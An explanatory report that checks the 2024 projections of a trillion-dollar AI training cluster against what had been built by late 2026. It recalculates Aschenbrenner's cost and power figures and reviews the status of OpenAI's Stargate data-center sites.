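# The trillion-dollar AI cluster projections of 2024 and how their interim steps turned out

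## What was projected in 2024 and how a step is judged met

The "trillion-dollar cluster" is a projected computing facility for artificial intelligence that would cost more than $1 trillion, draw about 100 gigawatts of electricity and start work around 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecast it in June 2024. That year, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also reportedly had plans for a $100 billion computer in 2028, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wanted as much as $7 trillion for chip production.

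Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, mainly because developers used more chips. If that trend continued to the end of the decade, it would require machines far larger than any that exist now. The trend also implies intermediate sizes at earlier dates, so people can check it before then. The 2024 dates are well past, 2026 ends in less than a month, and the dates in 2027, 2028 and 2030 are still ahead.

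### The four sources

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates government, about a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity. One unnamed person said the project could require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* (2024). Under the plan, as summarized in Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the factories together. The report was based on a leak, and the Journal noted that the fundraising faced significant obstacles.

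The second source is also a leak. *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (2024), by Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati of the technology news site The Information, described a planned data center with millions of chips. It was published in late March 2024 and drew on three people involved in private talks about the proposal. The $100 billion figure came from one person who had spoken to Altman and another who had seen some of Microsoft's first estimates. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) reported that Stargate would be the fifth phase of a series, with a smaller fourth-phase computer around 2026. Microsoft did not comment directly on it.

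Aschenbrenner's essay, "Situational Awareness", followed in June. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm that bets on artificial general intelligence, so he was "not a disinterested party", as Axios put it in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. The essay is a forecast, and the only one of the four with a full timetable. He projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years and that worldwide AI investment would double every year.

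Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing for AI, published the study by Sevilla and colleagues in August. They asked whether electricity, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays would let training runs keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would likely be feasible by then, compared with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they left open whether anyone would pay for it. They put its power at about 6 gigawatts, far below Aschenbrenner's 100 gigawatts for the same year, because they assumed more efficient chips and longer runs. Their conclusion is about feasibility, so it would still stand if no company attempted such a run, unlike a forecast that a cluster will be built.

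### Terms and units

A *cluster* is a set of AI chips with a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The 2024 projections are about the largest cluster any developer uses for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI supercomputer" for much the same thing, but requires it to be on one contiguous campus. An *AI data center*, or *site*, is a building or group of nearby buildings that houses AI chips. It may hold one cluster or several.

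Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips in a cluster is a poor measure of its computing power. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the peak performance of one H100, a chip Nvidia sold in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The cluster that trained GPT-4 had an estimated 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so Aschenbrenner counts that cluster as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on the numerical precision used. Sevilla and colleagues converted a planned Amazon cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips into about 66,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and 33,000 at 8-bit.

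Power is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW. *IT power* is the capacity the computing hardware needs, and *facility power* adds cooling and other overhead. By default, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, so a site with 1,000 MW of IT power needs 1,200 to 1,400 MW in all. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, so his gigawatt figures are closer to facility power.

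All of these are capacities. The sites that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to its *Data centers*, because chips are sometimes idle or need maintenance. The difference matters when comparing a site's capacity in gigawatts with a country's annual electricity output.

An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner assumed that the largest clusters would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2, or ten every two years.

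*Capital expenditure*, or *capex*, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Hyperscalers* are the four largest builders of data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. A *run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion.

*Advanced packaging* joins a processor to its memory in one unit. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does this with a process named CoWoS. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. In 2024 Sevilla and colleagues judged that shortages of advanced packaging and HBM were limiting the supply of AI chips more than any shortage of the silicon itself.

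### The cost of a cluster and the cost of a training run

In 2024 people often gave the cost of training GPT-4 as about $100 million. That figure is the price of using a machine for a few months, so comparing it with the full price of a $100 billion computer gives a misleading thousandfold jump.

GPT-4's training cluster cost much more than its training run. Suppose, as Aschenbrenner did, that an hour on one A100 costs $1. A run on 25,000 of them for 100 days, a commonly guessed length for GPT-4, uses 60 million chip-hours and costs $60 million. But the owner has to pay for the chips over their working life. Two to three years of the same chips at the same price cost between $440 million and $660 million, which Aschenbrenner rounded to $500 million. That is about eight times the cost of the run, because the run takes up only a small part of the chips' life. The gap is wider when measured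 by purchase price instead of rental price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy, while the run's share of hardware and energy cost $40 million.

Renting does not remove the larger cost, because somebody has to build the cluster before anyone can rent it. As Aschenbrenner argued, a developer that wants one of the largest clusters in the world cannot rent it for just three months, and it also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. Later accounts support this, including Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws partly on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but compares only three companies.

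The gap between the cost of a training run and the cost of its cluster has persisted at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours, which would cost $490 million at about $2 an hour. Colossus, the Memphis cluster that trained it, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. It would take 200,000 chips 51 days to supply 246 million hours.

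The 2024 figures of $100 billion and $1 trillion are therefore prices for clusters, so the price of a training run is the wrong comparison.

### Rules for judging a step

Only operating capacity, meaning what a site can draw today, counts toward a step. Planned capacity is what the owner expects when construction ends, and contracted capacity exists only in an agreement. Adding the three together would count some megawatts twice and include others that may never be built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a 2026 review of OpenAI's American sites, has an example of each problem. The site in Shackelford County, Texas, had a projected capacity of 2 GW and a current capacity of zero. At Abilene, also in Texas, OpenAI had planned to expand to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

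A site is also not always one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an operator or an owner of the hardware, but notes that they "may or may not be networked together". Its ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, cautions that one training run need not occupy a whole site. A site's capacity is therefore an upper limit on the size of any cluster inside it. If the world's largest site falls short of a step, no single cluster has reached it. If a site does reach it, a cluster of that size could exist there, but confirming that one does requires evidence about the network or a particular training run.

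Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. Aschenbrenner recognized that this would make finding power much easier, but his timetable is for individual clusters, so the combined capacity of distant sites does not satisfy it.

The third rule is to keep total AI spending separate from the cost of a single cluster. For 2026, Aschenbrenner projected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide and a largest cluster costing tens of billions. If the industry spends several hundred billion dollars in a year, that may bear out the first figure, but it doesn't test the second. The name Stargate can cause the same confusion, because the $500 billion Stargate project of 2025 covers many sites, while the $100 billion Stargate of the 2024 leak was one supercomputer.

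Aschenbrenner called his tables "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations", so this report judges his steps approximately. His steps for the largest cluster are a factor of ten apart. This report counts a cluster toward the step closest to it in ratio, so anything from about 0.3 to 3 GW fits the 1 GW step. His worldwide investment figures are only about a factor of four apart, so the margin there is a factor of two either way. Thresholds such as a $100 billion revenue run rate have no adjacent steps and are met only if the stated value is reached. Measurement errors seldom matter on this scale, because Epoch AI expects four out of five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

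A more important weakness is that the power, chip and cost estimates are usually not independent. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's IT power first, often from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It then derives the number of chips from the power and the types of chip the owner has been buying. It also derives the cost from the power, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power ($26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities). If a site reaches the 2026 figures for power, chips and cost all at once, all three results may therefore depend on a single power estimate. A chip count or price that the owner has disclosed is stronger evidence.

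Each step gets one of four verdicts. It is *met* if the stated quantity existed by the end of the year named. It is *partly met* if only some of that quantity existed by then, or if it existed in a different form, such as a site of the right size without evidence that it runs as one cluster. It is *missed* if its year has passed and neither applies, and *not yet due* if its year is after 2026.

### The dated steps

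The table's columns for the largest cluster and the industry come from Aschenbrenner. He wrote in the middle of 2024, so his row for that year was partly a description rather than a projection. He gave AI's power use as a share of American electricity output only for scale and did not expect all of that use to be in the United States. Altman's $7 trillion has no row because it was a sum to raise, with no amount due in a particular year.

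| Due | Largest training cluster | AI industry worldwide, per year | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW, billions of dollars | $150 billion invested; 5–10 million H100-equivalents shipped; 1–2% of US electricity; 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge output | OpenAI at a revenue run rate of about $10 billion by early 2025 (Aschenbrenner) |
| 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW, tens of billions | $500 billion; tens of millions shipped; 5% of US electricity; 25% of TSMC's leading-edge output | A large technology company at a $100 billion run rate from AI (Aschenbrenner); fourth-phase Microsoft computer for OpenAI (Reuters) |
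| 2027 | None | More than $1 trillion invested | None |
| 2028 | About 10 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW, hundreds of billions | $2 trillion; 100 million shipped; 20% of US electricity; all of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity | Stargate launches, at a cost of up to $100 billion (Reuters) |
| 2030 | About 100 million H100-equivalents, 100 GW, more than $1 trillion | $8 trillion; many hundreds of millions shipped; 100% of US electricity; four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity | Training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible, with single campuses of 1–5 GW (Sevilla and colleagues) |

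## How the trillion-dollar cluster figures were calculated

Aschenbrenner published the inputs to his timetable, so anyone can recalculate it. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and multiplied its size by ten for every two years that followed. He then multiplied the number of chips by a price per chip to estimate cost, and by a power draw per chip to estimate power use. A separate table in Situational Awareness covers AI investment worldwide.

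### The starting point and the growth rate

Aschenbrenner's cluster table begins in 2022 because OpenAI reported that GPT-4 finished training that August, although the company released the model in 2023. The 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4 are equivalent to 8,300 to 12,500 H100s, which he rounded to 10,000.

The growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year comes from Epoch AI's database of training runs. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) attributed the trend mostly to rising investment and partly to chips designed for AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier, or nearly an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner did not use this faster rate because he regarded part of the jump as a one-off. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, developers had moved from a small experiment to filling a whole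 data center, and after that each larger model needed a new and bigger cluster.

Aschenbrenner's rate of 3.2-fold a year describes the computation in a training run, but he applied it to the size of the cluster. The two can grow at different speeds, because a developer can also run the same cluster for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers rose only 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while the duration of the largest training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year. When they counted only company-owned machines and rated each in the number format in which it is fastest, they got about threefold. Aschenbrenner's rate is therefore at the upper end of the estimates for clusters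 and well below the estimate for training runs.

### From chips to dollars and gigawatts

To estimate the price, he assumed that an H100 costs $25,000 and that chips make up half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going to networking, cooling, the building, power and staff. Each H100-equivalent then costs $50,000, so 10,000 of them cost $500 million, which matches his estimate from rental prices. He took the one-half share from an analysis of Meta's 24,000-chip H100 cluster in the newsletter Pytorch to Atoms. As he read it, chips were about 40 percent of the total cost, or about 50 percent without the cost of capital.

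He assumed each H100-equivalent used 1,000 watts of power in every year from 2022 to 2030. The chip alone draws 700 watts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage. He expected some gains in efficiency and chose 1,000 watts as a round number.

The table below compares his cost entries with the same calculation done at constant prices and with his assumed improvement in computing per dollar of 35 percent a year. He did not say when the improvement starts, so the last two columns count it from 2022 and from 2024.

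| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | His cost entry | Constant prices | 35% a year from 2022 | 35% a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions | $5 billion | $2.7 billion | $5 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions | $50 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
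| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | $500 billion | $83 billion | $150 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | More than $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $450 billion | $830 billion |

At constant prices the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion, so the $1 trillion estimate depends on chips getting cheaper. If computing per dollar improves by 35 percent a year, computing becomes about 11 times cheaper over the eight years from 2022 and about 6 times cheaper over the six years from 2024. The cluster would then cost about $450 billion or $830 billion, both below $1 trillion. Counting from 2024 makes more sense because the calculation uses a price of $25,000 per H100, which was roughly the price that year. Aschenbrenner noted that the real cost might be higher because today's clusters use power from old plants that are already paid off, whereas the owner of a very large cluster would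 have to build new ones.

He seems to have chosen the 35 percent to fit the answer. He wrote that a rate of about that size "would give us the 1T cost", but the evidence he cited supports a lower rate. By his account, computing per dollar for the best AI chips had improved less than tenfold in a decade, which is under 26 percent a year, and he expected progress to slow. At 26 percent, the 2030 cluster would cost $790 billion counted from 2022 or $1.3 trillion counted from 2024. At 35 percent, it would cost less than $1 trillion from either starting year. His $1 trillion price is therefore a fair result of his inputs, though he never showed the step that leads to it.

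### How far the answer moves with each input

Each row of the next table changes one input for the 2030 cluster and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | H100-equivalents | Cost, prices falling from 2022 | Cost, prices falling from 2024 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $450 billion | $830 billion | 100 GW |
| Clusters grow 2.5-fold a year | 15 million | $70 billion | $125 billion | 15 GW |
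| Clusters grow fourfold a year | 660 million | $3 trillion | $5.4 trillion | 660 GW |
| An H100 costs $30,000 | 100 million | $540 billion | $990 billion | 100 GW |
| Chips are 40% of the cost | 100 million | $570 billion | $1 trillion | 100 GW |
| Computing per dollar improves 26% a year | 100 million | $790 billion | $1.3 trillion | 100 GW |
| Computing per dollar improves 49% a year | 100 million | $210 billion | $460 billion | 100 GW |
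| 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent | 100 million | $450 billion | $830 billion | 140 GW |

The growth rate affects the result far more than any other input because it compounds for eight years. A difference of 0.1 OOM a year, within the spread of published estimates, changes the size of the 2030 cluster more than sixfold. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured, there would be no trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, and that year's cluster would be only slightly larger than the one Aschenbrenner expected for 2028. At the fourfold annual growth that Sevilla and colleagues extrapolated for training runs, the 2030 cluster would need more electricity than the United States produces.

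Chip prices affect the total less. Epoch AI priced the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, so his $25,000 was slightly low. Correcting it adds 10 to 20 percent.

Computing per dollar has so far improved faster than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A single change of generation is weak evidence for a trend through 2030. The estimate also covers only chips, and it values the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves at close to what their manufacturing partners charge, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Still, at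 49 percent a year, the 2030 cluster would cost less than half a trillion dollars, and a developer with a trillion to spend could buy more than twice the computing he projected.

### The cost of a gigawatt

The cluster table is inconsistent about cost per gigawatt, and this matters more than any single input. In the 2022 row, a $500 million cluster draws 10 megawatts, which is $50 billion per gigawatt. In the 2030 row, a $1 trillion cluster draws 100 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's inputs explains why a gigawatt of AI data center should cost one-fifth as much. The drop comes from his assumption that computing per dollar improves every year while computing per watt stays the same.

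He held power per H100-equivalent constant because he thought chip designers had already gained most of what they could from specializing chips for AI and using less precise arithmetic. Further efficiency gains would have to come from better manufacturing, which is slow. He made the same argument about computing per dollar, yet still assumed it would improve by 35 percent a year. He also said that if a breakthrough made chips much more efficient, he would expect developers to use just as much power and get more computing from it. On that reading, 100 gigawatts is how much power he thought developers would be willing to use, and 100 million H100-equivalents underestimates the computing it would support.

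His cost column is hard to reconcile with a constant 1 kilowatt per unit of computing. Half of the $50,000 he allowed for each H100-equivalent is for things other than chips, and much of that pays for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which scale with power. If each unit still needs 1 kilowatt in 2030, those items will cost about as much per unit as before. At $25,000 for each of 100 million units, the non-chip half alone would come to $2.5 trillion. That is a high estimate, since it includes networking, which may get cheaper, but it shows that $10 billion per gigawatt would buy little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated a typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

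The measured trends do not support assuming a constant kilowatt for a given amount of computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers, including cooling and other overhead, delivered 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year. For the chips alone, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a slightly faster rate, and its overview *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40 percent in 2026. As a result, hardware cost and power have risen almost in step, at 1.9-fold and 2.0-fold a year, and the hardware cost per gigawatt has barely changed. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts, or $23 billion per gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and projected a machine with $200 billion of hardware drawing 9 gigawatts, or $22 billion per gigawatt.

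That 2030 machine would have 100 times the performance of Colossus, or about 20 million H100-equivalents. Five of them would match Aschenbrenner's 100 million, cost $1 trillion in hardware alone and draw 45 gigawatts. By this check, his price is about right, but his power figure is more than twice too high. A second calculation gives an even lower power figure. If an H100 needed 1.4 kilowatts in 2024, as SemiAnalysis estimated, and efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, each H100-equivalent would need about 0.24 kilowatts in 2030, and 100 million would need 24 gigawatts.

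The error is small at first and grows with time. At the same rate of improvement, 1 million H100-equivalents would need about 0.8 gigawatts in 2026, close to his estimate of 1 gigawatt, while 10 million would need about 4.3 gigawatts in 2028, less than half his estimate of 10. In 2024, he cited a rumored 1-gigawatt site in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents as a sign that the 2026 cluster was on its way. Even that site would have had only about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

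Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, made a similar calculation for a hypothetical American government project at the end of 2027. They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, while Aschenbrenner's rule would give 27 gigawatts. They assumed that hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year and that chips run at 40 percent utilization. The utilization assumption explains part of the difference, because it makes their figure closer to average use than to the capacity an owner has to build. Without it, their figure would be about 18.5 gigawatts. They also concluded from newer data that a data center of the size Aschenbrenner expected around 2028 could train a model with about ten times as much computation as he had estimated.

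The figures in the 2030 row do not describe a single cluster. At $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for 20 to 33 gigawatts, and a 100-gigawatt cluster costs $3 trillion to $5 trillion. Of the row's three quantities, power is the most likely to be wrong for a $1 trillion cluster.

A smaller problem is that his comparison with the national electricity supply assumes the cluster runs at full capacity all year. A 100-gigawatt cluster would then use 876 terawatt-hours, and the United States produces about 4,250 a year, which gives his figure of more than 20 percent. Real sites average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would lower the share to 12 to 16 percent.

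### Total AI investment

The investment table starts from $150 billion in 2024, the midpoint of a $100 billion to $200 billion range. Aschenbrenner expected Nvidia's data-center revenue to reach about $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. He estimated that close to half of data-center spending goes to things other than chips, so Nvidia's sales alone would imply nearly $200 billion in total spending. He also estimated that the large technology companies would together spend $50 billion to $100 billion more on capex than the year before because of AI, and they were cutting other projects to free up money for AI.

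From there he doubled the total every year, a rate he called his "best guess" and did not derive from a measured trend. Doubling $150 billion twice gives $600 billion for 2026. His figure of $500 billion better fits a start of $125 billion, but the difference is well within his rounding.

He did not show how he got the electricity and TSMC columns after 2024, but they can be reconstructed. The electricity share matches one year's chip shipments running nonstop at 1 kilowatt each. For TSMC, he estimated that about 35 H100s fit on one wafer and that the company could process about 250,000 wafers a month on its two newest production processes, which is enough for 105 million H100s a year. Both columns work out to nearly the same number of chips.

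| Year | Investment, his table | $150 billion doubled yearly | H100-equivalents shipped, his table | Number implied by his electricity share | Number implied by his TSMC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10 million | 5–10 million |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion | Tens of millions | 24 million | 26 million |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | About 100 million | 97 million | 105 million |
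| 2030 | $8 trillion | $9.6 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 485 million | 420 million |

The electricity and TSMC columns therefore restate the shipment figure in other units, with the same power and silicon area per H100-equivalent in 2030 as in 2024, so they are not separate evidence for the projection. The price per H100-equivalent doesn't fall for most of the period either. In 2024, $150 billion buys 5 to 10 million of them, at $15,000 to $30,000 each. In 2028, $2 trillion buys 100 million, at $20,000 each. At 35 percent a year, the price should have fallen by more than two-thirds in those four years.

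The electricity column also counts only the chips shipped in a given year, although chips from earlier years would still be running. When shipments double annually, those earlier chips add almost as many again. Leaving them out makes the 2030 estimate too low, but assuming a constant kilowatt per chip makes it too high. If chips start at 1.4 kilowatts in 2024 and become 1.34 times as efficient each year, everything shipped from 2024 to 2030 would need about 330 gigawatts. That is about two-thirds of American electricity output, compared with all of it in his table.

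Total investment grows more slowly than the largest cluster because Aschenbrenner expected that cluster to take a rising share of the world's chips. In 2024 many companies had clusters close to the largest in size, but he expected a few leading developers to dominate later. In his figures, the largest cluster takes 1 to 2 percent of a year's chip shipments in 2024 and more than a fifth in 2030. He compared a doubling of total spending with a roughly threefold growth in the largest cluster's computing. If computing gets 35 percent cheaper each year, the cost of that cluster rises only about 2.3-fold, so the gap in spending growth is smaller than his comparison suggests.

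A fifth of world output for one training cluster is hard to reconcile with his expectation that most chips will go to inference, the work of running finished models for users. He pointed out that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. When he went through the cluster table on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he stressed that the numbers covered "just the training cluster" and that inference chips would come on top. If inference takes a large majority and one cluster takes a fifth, little is left for other developers' training clusters.

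As an outside check on the investment table, he cited the chipmaker AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027. He estimated that this implied more than $700 billion of total AI spending, which he called close to his own 2027 figure of more than $1 trillion.

### How firmly he held the numbers

Aschenbrenner thought it well within the error bars that a trillion dollars would buy 4.5 orders of magnitude more computing than the GPT-4 cluster had, instead of 4. That would be about 316 million H100-equivalents. At 1 kilowatt each they would need 316 gigawatts, so this higher estimate also depends on chips becoming more efficient.

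Aschenbrenner was more confident about the earlier steps than the later ones. Elsewhere in the book, he called a cluster two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4's, costing tens of billions of dollars, "very likely" by the end of 2027, a year after its date in the table. He called a cluster closer to three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4's, costing $100 billion or more, "plausible" by the same date. He also wrote that he had almost certainly got important parts of the book wrong and that he was describing the single most likely scenario among many.

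Distributed training was a key uncertainty for him. If a developer could split one training run across 100 locations, a 100-gigawatt cluster would become 100 sites of 1 gigawatt each, though the chips would cost the same.

He also did not think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of a human expert, required a trillion-dollar cluster. He considered it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion or less would be enough, and his table puts a $100 billion cluster at about 2028. The trillion-dollar cluster was for training and running systems more capable than people, or for reaching AGI if it proved harder than he expected. Unlike the forecasts for 2026 and 2028, the 2030 forecast depended on what developers wanted after AGI, which he expected by about 2027. They would build the trillion-dollar cluster only if they, or a government, still wanted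 ten times more computing power. He thought they would because having the most computing power would probably still matter.

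## The $100 billion Stargate plan and what was built

Aschenbrenner forecast what the whole industry would do, while The Information reported in March 2024 on a single plan that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing. The plan had an owner, a customer, a launch year and a price. Most of those details can now be compared with what was built.

### The plan in March 2024

In March 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI were midway through the third phase of a five-phase supercomputer plan, according to Reuters' summary of the report. The smaller fourth-phase machine, due around 2026, could cost $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. Stargate, the fifth phase, was planned to launch in the United States in 2028. Officials discussed expanding it by 2030 to a size that could need as much as 5 gigawatts.

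The plan could cost more than $115 billion, over three times Microsoft's capital expenditure the year before, and the sources expected Microsoft to provide most of the money. For comparison, a Microsoft executive said in 2023 that the supercomputer OpenAI was then using had probably cost more than several hundred million dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to build ‘Stargate’ supercomputer with millions of chips for OpenAI* (2024).

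The $100 billion figure was an early estimate, and Microsoft had not yet approved the project. One source told The Information that Microsoft's decision to go ahead would depend partly on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its AI. Microsoft said only that it was always planning the next generation of infrastructure.

### How the name moved to another project

In January 2025 OpenAI reused the Stargate name for a new company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft, which had been expected to finance the 2024 plan, was not among them. The announcement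 named Microsoft as a technology partner and added that OpenAI would keep increasing its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The January 2025 announcement included no figure in gigawatts. Eight months later, OpenAI (2025) described it as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", and the company has used 10 gigawatts as the target since.

The venture's boundaries have also become vague. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the sites that OpenAI is developing with Oracle apparently lie outside the joint venture with SoftBank, although OpenAI calls them Stargate sites. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the name had become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans.

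Microsoft continued to build large training sites for OpenAI under the name Fairwater, mainly in Wisconsin and Atlanta. It remained OpenAI's primary cloud provider while OpenAI developed Stargate with other partners, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. Herrera (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was one of Fairwater's largest customers, alongside the French developer Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft's own model teams. Microsoft is therefore still paying for supercomputers that OpenAI uses, as in the plan leaked in 2024, but the Stargate name now refers to sites that Microsoft does not own.

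### The Stargate sites

In September 2025, OpenAI announced five American sites in addition to the first one at Abilene, Texas, and it later added one in Michigan. The table below gives facility power for these seven sites from Epoch AI's April 2026 review, with later information where available. The figures for Pike County and Abu Dhabi are IT power, so their facility power would be 20 to 40 percent higher.

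| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Operating capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW | About 1.2 GW (estimate) | All eight buildings probably running since November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | None | First building expected in August 2027, the tenth in late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | 2.2 GW | None | Under construction, completion expected in late 2028 |
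| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | None in April 2026 | Under construction, completion expected in late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | None in April 2026 | Under construction, completion expected in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | None in April 2026 | Under construction, completion expected in late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | None in April 2026 | Some land cleared, no completion date |
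| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8 GW (IT) | None | Lease signed in August 2026, first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 | 1 GW (IT) | None confirmed | First 0.2 GW due by the end of 2026 |
| Abilene expansion | Crusoe | 0.9 GW | None | Dropped by OpenAI, taken over by Microsoft |
| United Kingdom | | | None | Paused |
| Norway | | | None | Dropped |

Abilene is the only one of these sites that has certainly been running AI chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates its first building to September 2025 and estimates that the eighth came into use around November 1, 2026. That would give the site 824 MW of IT power, about 1 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Epoch AI inferred the last quarter of that capacity by assuming that the last two buildings would take as long to fit out as an earlier one. The best direct evidence is an Oracle executive's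 statement to investors on September 10, 2026, that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer.

In the first version of its April review, Epoch AI put Abilene at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked finished in satellite images. It halved the figure days later, after Oracle posted that 200 MW of IT power was operational. Satellite images can show a finished roof and chillers, but not whether the chips inside are running.

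Construction at the other sites is behind some of the dates the companies gave. In September 2025 OpenAI expected the Lordstown site to operate in 2026 and thought that it and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW by March 2027. In April 2026 Epoch AI could see no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown, where the community has since banned future data centers. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building at Shackelford County in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) found state filings that list its completion as February 2027, and allows another six months to install and test the equipment.

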